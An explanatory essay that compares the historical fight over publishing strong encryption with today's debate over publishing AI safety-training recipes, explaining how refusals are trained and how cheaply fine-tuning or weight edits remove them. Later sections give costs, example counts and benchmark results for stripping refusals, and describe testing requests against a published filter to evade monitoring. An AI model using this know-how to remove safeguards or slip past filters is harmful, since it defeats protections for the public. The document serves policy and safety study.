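# Publishing strong cryptography and publishing alignment training recipes: what the first debate teaches about the second

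## What is being published, and why it is disputed

From the mid-1970s until about 2000, the United States government and a loose coalition of academics, programmers and companies argued over whether people could freely publish and export strong encryption. AI researchers and governments are now having a comparable argument about post-training recipes. A post-training recipe is the data, objectives, code and settings that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, including refusing to help with harm. In both disputes, the same material is useful to people with good and bad purposes, and once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

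### Ciphers, keys and the government's objection

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into gibberish and back. The procedure requires a key, which only the people entitled to read the message should have. In the oldest textbook example, the procedure is to move every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and the key is that number. The English alphabet allows only 25 useful keys, so an eavesdropper can try them all in a few minutes.

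Modern ciphers have far more keys. A key of $n$ binary digits can take $2^n$ values, so each extra digit doubles the eavesdropper's work. DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, had 56-digit keys. There are about $7 \times 10^{16}$ such keys, and a machine that tests a trillion keys a second can try them all in 20 hours. With 128-digit keys, the same machine would need about $10^{19}$ years. A cipher counts as strong when it has too many keys to try and nobody knows a much faster way to break it.

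Strong ciphers were a problem for intelligence agencies, which read foreign messages, and for the police, who search files and tap phones with a court's permission. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by a National Research Council expert panel, pointed out that a tool which protects the public's information from theft is equally available to terrorists. The report also had ordinary cases in mind, such as a suspect who keeps incriminating files on a computer or two people who discuss a crime over the phone. If the suspect has encrypted the files well, police with a search warrant can seize them but can't read them.

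Only the use of cryptography for secrecy raises this difficulty. Cryptography also lets a bank check that nobody has altered a payment order, and the panel's summary, in the National Academies Press edition, treats such uses as harmless to the work of police and spies. The same summary describes the older American policy of protecting the country's own military and diplomatic messages while using export controls to deny foreign adversaries the same benefit. According to the National Research Council, one purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong encryption, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would become less able to read intercepted messages in the long run.

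### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed way of combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a model into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer questions reliably and to refuse some of them.

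Most developers keep the details of post-training private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes them. It published its *Olmo 3* announcement on 20 November 2025, with an update to version 3.1 on 12 December. Ai2 has released newer models, but *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) covers only base models and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) covers a specialised research agent, so Olmo 3.1 is still the better example of a complete recipe for training an assistant.

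Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, go through the recipe stage by stage. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, they pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. They then added smaller amounts of higher-quality text and of long documents. All this took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips. The first round of post-training took about nine days and had three steps:

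- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The version of Olmo that reasons at length before answering had 2.25 million prompts.
- Preference tuning, in which it learns from 200,000 pairs of answers to favour the better one of each pair. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the better answers and a tiny one from the same family wrote the worse.
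- Reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a checking program or another model gives each answer a score $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$, which is the amount by which it beats or misses the average of its group.

At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million. For version 3.1, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips.

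Refusals come largely, but not entirely, from the small part of this material labelled "safety". That label covers about 86,000 of the 2.25 million fine-tuning prompts, just under 4%, and about 6% of the preference pairs. Ai2 reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3, an earlier recipe, and had DeepSeek's R1 model write new answers. The prompts for reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety. Yet the extra reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on one test of disguised harmful requests from 25.6% in version 3.0 to 71.7% in version 3.1. Somebody who read only the safety examples would therefore misjudge how often the model refuses.

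More refusal is not always better, either. The same test includes harmless requests that look like harmful ones, and the share of these that Olmo answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3% between the two versions. K2-V2, another open model that Ettinger and colleagues tested, refused 99.6% of the harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

Besides Olmo's weights, Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of training, the code for data cleaning, training and testing, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider can use these to rerun a stage with one ingredient changed and see what happens.

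### What can be released

People can publish different things about a cipher or a model, and each leaves the recipient with a different amount of work. This is a rough ranking, from the least ready for use to the most.

| What comes out | For a cipher | For a language model | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | Two strangers can agree on a key over an open line | Examples of refusals teach a model to refuse | Nearly everything |
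| A paper | A full description of the procedure | A report on the training stages | Skill, and for a model also data, code and chips |
| Data | No real counterpart | Olmo's fine-tuning examples | A base model, training code, chips |
| Code | The source of an encryption program | Ai2's training programs | For a cipher, a computer; for a model, data, a base model and chips |
| Weights | No real counterpart | Olmo 3.1 itself | A computer large enough to run it |
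| A tool or hosted service | A ready-made encryption program | A chatbot on a website | At most an account |

The two gaps in the cipher column matter for any comparison. The source code of an encryption program is nearly the whole product, because compiling it produces a working program. The training code of a language model produces nothing without the data and the chips, while the weights work without the training code. Publishing encryption source code is therefore probably the wrong comparison for publishing training code.

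Hosted services are hard to rank because they are the easiest to use but give outsiders little of the model. Bengio and colleagues order model releases by how much of the model outsiders get. Their order starts with a model that nobody outside can use, followed by a chatbot on a website, access through a programming interface, fine-tuning through such an interface, downloadable weights, and finally weights with data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without. The owner of a hosted service can monitor it and switch it off, which nobody can do to a downloaded file.

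Disputes about "openness" often go wrong because the two sides have different levels of release in mind. Bengio and colleagues explain that most of the models people call open source are only open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights but the developer withholds the training code and data. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it.

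The confusion has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act exempts models under "free and open-source licences" from most of its obligations, unless they count as a systemic risk. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this phrase has two natural readings with opposite results. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models all lose the exemption under the strict reading, which De Gregorio takes to require the training data as well as the weights, and their developers might stop releasing them. If downloadable weights are enough, some capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. This second worry seems weaker, because the exception for systemic risk ought to catch the most capable of them. Encryption raised a similar problem in 1994, when American officials let a textbook with complete program listings leave the country freely but demanded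 an export licence for a diskette with the same programs on it.

Arguments about one kind of release can also be misapplied to another. Ai2 holds that open weights alone are not enough, and in November 2026 it complained that researchers often get only the final weights, without the checkpoints, data and code that would show how a model developed. This is an argument for publishing recipes, and it gives little support to a company that releases only weights. The usual argument against open weights is that anyone can alter them and nobody can get them back. That argument has little force against a company that publishes its safety data but keeps the weights on its own servers.

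### Adding safeguards, removing them, and holding the weights

A recipe for adding safeguards is useful only to someone who has a model and the means to train it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives a recent recipe for safety training in many languages, based on Ai2's. The researchers took the Olmo fine-tuning data, replaced much of Ai2's safety material with their own, and trained several existing models on the result. They also had a model write short harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones. Without those, nearly every short request in their safety data would have been paired with a refusal, which is presumably one way to end up with a model like K2-V2. The researchers could replace Ai2's safety examples because Ai2 had published them and said where each came from.

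Safeguard removal means changing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A description of how to do it can range from a remark in a paper to a finished program, but it is useless without a model to apply it to. According to De Gregorio, removing safeguards takes far fewer resources than training the model.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and change the model without knowing how the developer made it. They can also run it without the filters that developers often put around a hosted model to block harmful requests and answers. Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent outsiders from changing a model, though, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service (Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example), which lets customers change how a model behaves without having its weights.

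A method for removing safety training adds less when more is already public. Ai2 releases Olmo's base model, which has not been trained on any of the post-training safety data, so a removal method gives Olmo's users less that is new than it gives users of a model released only in its finished version.

The encryption dispute was simpler in one respect, because the published cipher was itself the protection and governments objected that it protected people too well. People who object to publishing a safety recipe are concerned about what else the same files and knowledge allow. Hardly any of them object that the recipe makes models refuse too reliably.

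### Four questions for any control

A control is enforceable if someone can see, stop or punish a breach of it, and if no readily available substitute makes it pointless. Whether a rule about ciphers or models is enforceable depends on the answers to four questions.

American export rules on cryptography bound only people within reach of American law, so they did not apply to a programmer in Helsinki. A rule for American AI companies would have the same limit, because it would not bind DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that release some of the most capable open-weight models.

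A company that hosts a model can look for breaches by reading what its customers ask. De Gregorio observes that once people run the weights on their own machines, usage limits, access controls and monitoring all stop working, and it becomes hard to trace an attack to a particular model.

The release of a model's weights cannot be fully undone. Hosting sites can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will find a saved copy. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model, because its developer can only offer a new version and hope that people install it, while the owner of a hosted service can fix a flaw for every user at once.

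Restricting a publication does less good if a substitute is available. If a foreign shop sells an equally good cipher, an export licence mostly inconveniences the exporter. In AI policy, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it is called marginal risk. Asking about marginal risk is sensible, but it is hard to assess, and Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may add only a little risk to the one before while the total still grows large.

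A rule can do well on three of the questions and fail on the fourth. For example, a company that sells fine-tuning can bind its customers by contract, inspect their uploads and close their accounts, but these measures do little to stop a customer who can download a comparable model and train it at home.

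## Whether a safeguard can rest on a secret design

A developer who fears that published details will help attackers can keep them secret. Cryptographers distrust any security that depends on a secret design, and their rule against it goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. The system must not require secrecy, and it must cause no trouble if it falls into the enemy's hands. The correspondents must also be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. In modern terms, a cipher should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

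Kerckhoffs objected to secret designs because they leak. He meant systems with tables, codebooks or devices that the enemy must never see, such as the codebook the French army was then using. If many officers carry copies, the army may lose a copy in any battle, even if nobody is a traitor. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. The need for secrecy had also largely confined ciphers to commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

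A leaked key is a smaller problem than a leaked codebook because the correspondents can agree on a new key. But Kerckhoffs warned against counting on frequent key changes in the middle of a long campaign.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher to remain secure even if its design is published, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design, so an army could follow the principle and still keep its cipher's design secret. The argument for publishing also assumes that outsiders will find flaws the designers missed, and that the designers can fix those flaws before many people depend on the cipher. If either assumption is false, publication may mostly help the enemy.

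### AES, DES and HAWK

Both premises held up well in the competition that produced AES, now the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) describes how the competition began. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for a cipher that was publicly disclosed and free to use worldwide. By contrast, the government had classified the cipher used in the Clipper chip of 1993. NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, and over the next eight months outsiders sent it 28 papers and 56 sets of comments. They reported major attacks on five candidates. NIST confirmed the attacks on two of these, LOKI97 and MAGENTA, and a defect in a third, HPC, that made many of its keys equivalent to one another.

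None of the five reached the next round, although they were also among the slowest candidates and might have lost anyway. After a second round of public analysis, NIST chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in October 2000. Dropping a flawed candidate caused very little disruption because nobody was using it yet. But Nechvatal and colleagues report that NIST received no comments on the security of some candidates, so publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will study it.

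DES, the standard that AES replaced, is a less clear-cut case. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that nobody had published.

The attack starts with two messages, $a$ and $b$, whose difference the attacker knows. DES combines parts of the message with parts of the key $k$ by "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, which adds binary digits without carrying. The key then drops out of the difference:

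$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

DES next looks up the results in a set of tables. If a given difference between two inputs to a table often produces the same difference between the outputs, an attacker can predict a chain of differences without knowing the key. When the encrypted messages match the prediction, the attacker can learn part of the key. The designers therefore chose tables in which, of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, at most 8 produce the same output difference. A chain that passes through $n$ active tables then holds with a probability of at most about $(1/4)^n$, and they designed the cipher to make $n$ large.

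After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept all this secret because the attack worked on many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead over other countries. The secret lasted until about 1990, when Sean Murphy published the method. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it to break a version of DES with eight of the usual sixteen rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher was much harder to break. The best such attack needed the target's own machine to encrypt about $2^{47}$ messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

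A small team of insiders working on DES knew about differential cryptanalysis some 15 years before outsiders published it, so outsiders are not the only people who find important flaws. Coppersmith was defending his own work when he described this, but the strength of full DES against the published attack supports his account. The secrecy also did harm. Many people suspected that the designers were hiding a deliberate weakness, and IBM could not answer them properly without revealing the attack. Other designers lacked the knowledge, and early published versions of the attack broke forms of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. The security of DES itself never depended on the secret, so DES satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, and the secrecy instead protected an advantage against other people's ciphers.

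The most recent case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key. HAWK's designers entered it in a NIST competition in June 2023, and in May 2026 it was one of the last nine candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, explaining on the Hawk website that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

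Open design worked as intended here, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack drew partly on published research. Earlier researchers had shown that anyone who could find a hidden symmetry could recover the key. The method for finding it came from Léo Ducas, whom NIST lists among HAWK's designers. But HAWK had survived two years of expert review before this. Anthropic recalls that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, was also broken late, by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Two years of public review is not enough to show that a new design is sound.

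### What a developer withholds from attackers

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a language model requires deciding what the key is. A cipher's key is secret and fairly easy to replace, and the designers can publish everything else as long as the key stays secret.

The developer of a hosted model keeps control of the weights, the accounts and the monitoring. Accounts are the easiest of these to replace, since the developer can close one in seconds. The weights are secret, but they make a poor key because replacing them means training the model again, and a stolen copy of the old version would still work.

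More basically, a cipher's users give the key only to people they trust, whereas a company gives a chatbot account to almost anyone who signs up, including people who want to misuse the model. They don't need to steal anything if they can find a request that the model will answer. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on attacks and reports that attackers who see only a model's answers already succeed at a high rate in many cases. Keeping the weights private prevents attackers from altering the model freely or running it unobserved, but it does not make the refusals hard to get around.

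An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has the safeguard, the knowledge it is supposed to guard, and the ability to edit both. This resembles copy protection, which is supposed to restrain the owner of the machine it runs on, more than encryption, which protects two people who trust each other from a third. A DVD player has to contain a key to the disc to play the film, so the film studios depended on owners not finding the key, and on the law when somebody did. That is how DVD decryption code came before the courts. Safety training in downloadable weights has the same problem, and publishing or hiding the recipe makes little difference.

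The comparison with a protected disc holds only if the attacker can edit the weights. If a bank downloads Olmo and puts it behind a chatbot on its website, the bank's customers cannot do this, so the safety training is as useful as it is in any other hosted model. The comparison also fails where the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. A protected disc always contains the film, but a developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Zingg and colleagues count this among the few safeguards that remain robust after the weights are released.

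The two premises about finding and repairing flaws apply differently to models. A model is much harder to read than a cipher. NIST described RC6, an AES finalist, as simple enough to memorise, but nobody could read all of Olmo's pretraining data or tell from looking at its weights how it will behave. Reviewers also can't confirm that a set of weights came from the published recipe. Programmers can compile published source code and compare the result with the distributed program bit by bit, but training involves some randomness, so a second run produces different weights.

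Outsiders find flaws in models by experimenting on them, even when the design is secret. Zingg and colleagues credit research on open-weight models with much of what is known about the vulnerabilities of language models, including closed ones. I think this is the best evidence for openness in their review, and it supports releasing weights at least as much as releasing recipes.

The argument fails on repair. Most software patches change a few lines, and people install them because the flaw threatens their own computers. Further training can leave a model's flaw in place, and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues think the only way to be certain the flaw is gone is to retrain from scratch, and even that may not be enough. Someone who wants a model's help in making a weapon also has no reason to install an update that stops the model from helping. The flaw threatens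 other people, who can't choose which version the attacker runs. HAWK's designers could withdraw it because it was still a candidate. For an open-weight model, the equivalent is to find the flaw before release, which means testing on the assumption that attackers will alter the weights.

### The missing security level

Cryptographers can state how strong a scheme is meant to be. HAWK's smaller proposed version aimed at the lowest of NIST's security levels, roughly as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimated that their attack reduced the work needed to recover its key from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ operations. That is about four trillion times fewer, but a machine performing a trillion operations a second would still need about ten trillion years. Nobody could break the scheme in practice, but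 its designers gave it up because it no longer met its stated security level.

No comparable number exists for alignment. Olmo's refusal rate on a test describes its response to those particular requests, and an attacker is free to write others. Even a very high refusal rate means little against someone persistent. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is

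$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If a model refuses 99% of attempts, so that $p$ is 0.01, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a hundred guesses at a 128-bit key, the chance is about $3 \times 10^{-37}$. Real attempts on a model are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will usually have a better chance than the formula gives.

A defender of the analogy could correctly reply that a cipher's stated strength is also only an estimate. HAWK's $2^{150}$ was the work required by the best known attack. Nechvatal and colleagues said that the safety margins of the AES candidates, which compare the number of rounds in a cipher with the number it seems to need, were also estimates. AES has nevertheless withstood attack for 25 years. The improved attack that Anthropic published alongside the one on HAWK works on seven of AES's ten rounds, requires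 an infeasible $2^{105}$ chosen messages, and does not break the full cipher.

One could try to rate a model's safeguards by the cost of the cheapest known way past them. Zingg and colleagues think that finding a vulnerability currently depends mainly on how much computing power someone will spend, so this rating would be meaningful. For open weights it would be very low, because removing the safeguards costs so little. For a hosted model, it could drop sharply as soon as somebody posted a new trick. Kerckhoffs told designers to make security depend entirely on the key, but that is good advice only if the key can provide that security, and at present nothing in a model's safety training can.

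### Publishing a hosted model's defences

Even for hosted models, where repair is easier, publishing the details may help attackers more than publishing a cipher does. An attacker who knows everything about AES still has $2^{128}$ keys to try. If a company publishes the filter that screens its chatbot's requests, an attacker can run a copy at home, test requests against it until one gets through, and send only that one. The company would never see the failed attempts, which its monitoring might have caught.

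Knowledge of how a detection system works can help someone avoid detection, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call transferability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Zingg and colleagues found some evidence in earlier studies that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful. They also cite work suggesting that people who know how a developer filters its training data can plant harmful examples that pass the filter. Published safety data can show attackers which languages it covers poorly, but it also lets other researchers fill the gap, as the multilingual recipe built on Ai2's data is meant to do. Models may also learn from published safety research that ends up in their training data.

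Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the net effect of disclosure on defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. A software vendor can often produce a fix within weeks and send it out automatically, but flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe complain that AI researchers adopted computer security's slogan that "security through obscurity" is ineffective, and did so without checking whether their own field had fixes as easy to make and distribute as software's.

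Hosted models fall between software and locks. The company that runs one can change a filter for every customer in a day, but it cannot easily remove the weakness in the model that the filter covers. It therefore has a decent case for keeping the current filter private while publishing its training methods and test results and letting outsiders attack the system. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this if the company also gives the full design to a team of testers and measures how well the filter works against an attacker who knows everything about it.

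## How one training method can add or remove a safeguard

A developer can publish how it trained its model to refuse, as Ai2 does, even if it keeps its filter private. The same kind of training can also make a model stop refusing. Training a model to refuse well takes a lot of data and testing, but researchers have removed refusals for between 20 cents and a few thousand dollars.

### Supervised fine-tuning

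A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make an approved answer to a request more probable. When the request is harmful, the approved answer is a refusal.

Suppose someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and the approved answer starts "I can't help". Before training, the model might give "I" a probability of 0.5, "can't" a probability of 0.1 once it has written "I", and "help" a probability of 0.8 after that. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. If training raises the middle number to 0.9, the opening's probability rises to 0.36. In general, training tries to minimise

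$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the approved answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives with its current weights $\theta$.

The model uses the same weights for every request, so training on one refusal also changes its answers to other requests. This is useful if the model then refuses the same request in different words, but a nuisance if it also refuses to help people who have forgotten their own passwords. Developers therefore also train on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and the multilingual recipe includes short examples of this kind.

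### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers but no bad ones, whereas preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a common way to do this, and Ettinger and colleagues used a version of it for Olmo. It minimises the following loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

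The symbols mean:

- $x$ is a request, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected answer (the "loser").
- $D$ is the set of all such examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer $y$ to the request $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, usually a copy of the model from just before preference training.
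- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to bring the loss down.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

In the earlier email example, $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ is a set of instructions. The reference model might give the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the instructions 0.40. (Real answers are long and have tiny probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Training starts from the reference model, so at first both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$.

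After some training, the refusal has a probability of 0.30 and the instructions 0.10. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the number inside $\sigma$ is now

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.30}{0.10} - 0.5 \log\frac{0.10}{0.40} \approx 0.55 + 0.69 = 1.24$$

Since $\sigma(1.24) \approx 0.78$, the loss has fallen to about 0.25. The pair's influence on further weight updates is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.22, so the pairs that the model has not yet learned now matter more.

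The objective is indifferent to which behaviour the data rewards, because no term in it refers to refusing or to harm.

The loss can also fall without the refusal becoming more likely. If the refusal's probability halved to 0.05 while the probability of the instructions fell to about 0.017, the loss would again be 0.25. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, some of which could be the same instructions in other words. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling loss that a safeguard works, and has to test the model on requests that were not in the training data.

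### Why removal is easier

A developer who adds refusals has to train the model to refuse harmful requests in every language and disguise while still answering the harmless requests that resemble them. These aims conflict, as they did for Olmo 3.1.

Someone who removes refusals doesn't face this conflict, because a model that answers everything also answers every harmless request. They don't need to cover every language or subject either, only the requests they care about. Removal can still fail by damaging the model so badly that its answers are useless, but the change can be small enough to leave most of the model's existing competence intact.

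Adding a safeguard has taken far more data than removing one. Ai2 used about 86,000 safety prompts in fine-tuning alone, while one early removal experiment needed ten examples. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a developer could probably also train a model to refuse crudely and indiscriminately with a few examples. Most of the 86,000 prompts serve to make refusals broad and accurate, which isn't necessary for someone trying to remove them.

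### The first measurements

Two experiments from late 2023 made it widely known that safety training can be removed cheaply. In the first, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that ten examples were enough to compromise the safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service.

Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a larger model, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, for less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists several similar results from the same period. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-weight version, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples.

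These models were weak by current standards, so the experiments showed that removing safeguards required few resources, but not that the resulting models were dangerous. Developers did not solve the problem quickly. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute still found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards.

### Measurements in 2026

The early results were hard to compare because each team used its own models, methods and tests. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in the same way to measure tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model. They tried nine kinds of change on each model, with 40 configurations for each kind, for up to 360 attempts per model.

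After each attempt, they scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. They also gave it 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and discarded any attempt that lowered its MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. Without this limit, some models scored high for harmfulness but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to a criminal.

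For all 21 models, the worst remaining attempt scored above 0.74. These models included five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against removal. Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained ones, but the difference went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so they could not conclude that post-training in general makes a model easier or harder to alter.

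The 0.74 is the best result from hundreds of attempts, and an attacker making only one or two would usually do worse. The score also measures only whether an answer looks helpful, and nobody followed the instructions to see if they worked. Even so, a determined amateur could easily make a few hundred attempts on a small model, and, strikingly, no model withstood the attack.

Removing refusals only exposes abilities that a model already has. Bengio and colleagues mention that OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that the models still fell below its threshold for high capability. The 21 models in the main comparison were small, with at most 8 billion weights. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), is a more serious case.

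In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that in 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded fully 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, 56 times. In another session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

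NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM-5.3 less favorably. Vonk reports that the center put the model about four months behind the best American models and gave it 61.1% on the same Chrome test, on which the best American model scored 100%. The center counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, which explains much of the difference from Anthropic's figures.

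GLM-5.3 normally refuses when someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways to get past these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 runs of each variant. According to Vonk, the model complied 64% of the time when the researchers used only ordinary messages, and 92% of the time when they used a kind of control that Anthropic's own interface does not offer. After the researchers edited the model's weights to remove the refusals, it complied every time.

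Fasano and colleagues contrast this with Claude models, against which the same attacks failed. But according to Vonk, Anthropic could try only the ordinary messages on Claude, since outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor the extra control. The comparison is therefore evidence that Claude resisted one approach and that keeping a model hosted rules out the other two.

Editing the weights took about 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in this work would need closer to 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. GLM-5.3 went from refusing more than 90% of clearly harmful requests to refusing between 2% and 12%, and its score on science questions did not drop.

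This is more than Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023, probably because GLM-5.3 is so large rather than because its safeguards are stronger. The weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, so an attacker also has to pay to run the model afterwards. As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a cheap open-weight competitor. But Hossain and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, found the same weakness in 21 other models.

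After launching the model in August, Zhipu had also held back the weights for two weeks to finish testing and strengthening its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues still describe the release as lacking meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model can refuse nine in ten harmful requests when released and almost none after someone edits it.

### Losing safeguards by accident

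People also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Toh and Jain, citing Qi and colleagues, report that fine-tuning on harmless data can degrade a model's safety training. For example, a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters gives it thousands of examples of complying and none of refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the answers in the new data, so the model can lose its tendency to refuse as its weights change.

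The hospital may never notice, because its staff will check whether the letters are accurate and are unlikely to ask the model for help with a crime. Hossain and colleagues complain that developers often test safety only on the original model. Toh and Jain take this to mean that a safety test of a released model provides little information about the versions other people make from it.

Publishing a safety recipe helps with this problem because a careful company can mix some of the published refusals into its own training data and then repeat the developer's safety tests. Hossain and colleagues include such methods in their survey of defences, but note that these methods depend on whoever controls the fine-tuning. They can therefore protect an honest company from its own mistakes, but a malicious user will not apply them.

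### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo that customers can remove a model's safeguards even when the developer keeps the weights private. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to another closed model through its fine-tuning service. Providers can screen the examples that customers upload, but Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training data got past such screening.

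Gomes concludes that restricting open-weight models does not fix the more fundamental weakness. That seems too strong because, as Toh and Jain point out, a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access. It can also test each customised model before switching it on. The shared weakness is a good reason to supervise fine-tuning services, but it does not make the two kinds of release equally risky.

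Gomes makes a stronger point about European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant, although few changes to a model matter more for safety.

### Which parts of a recipe help an attacker

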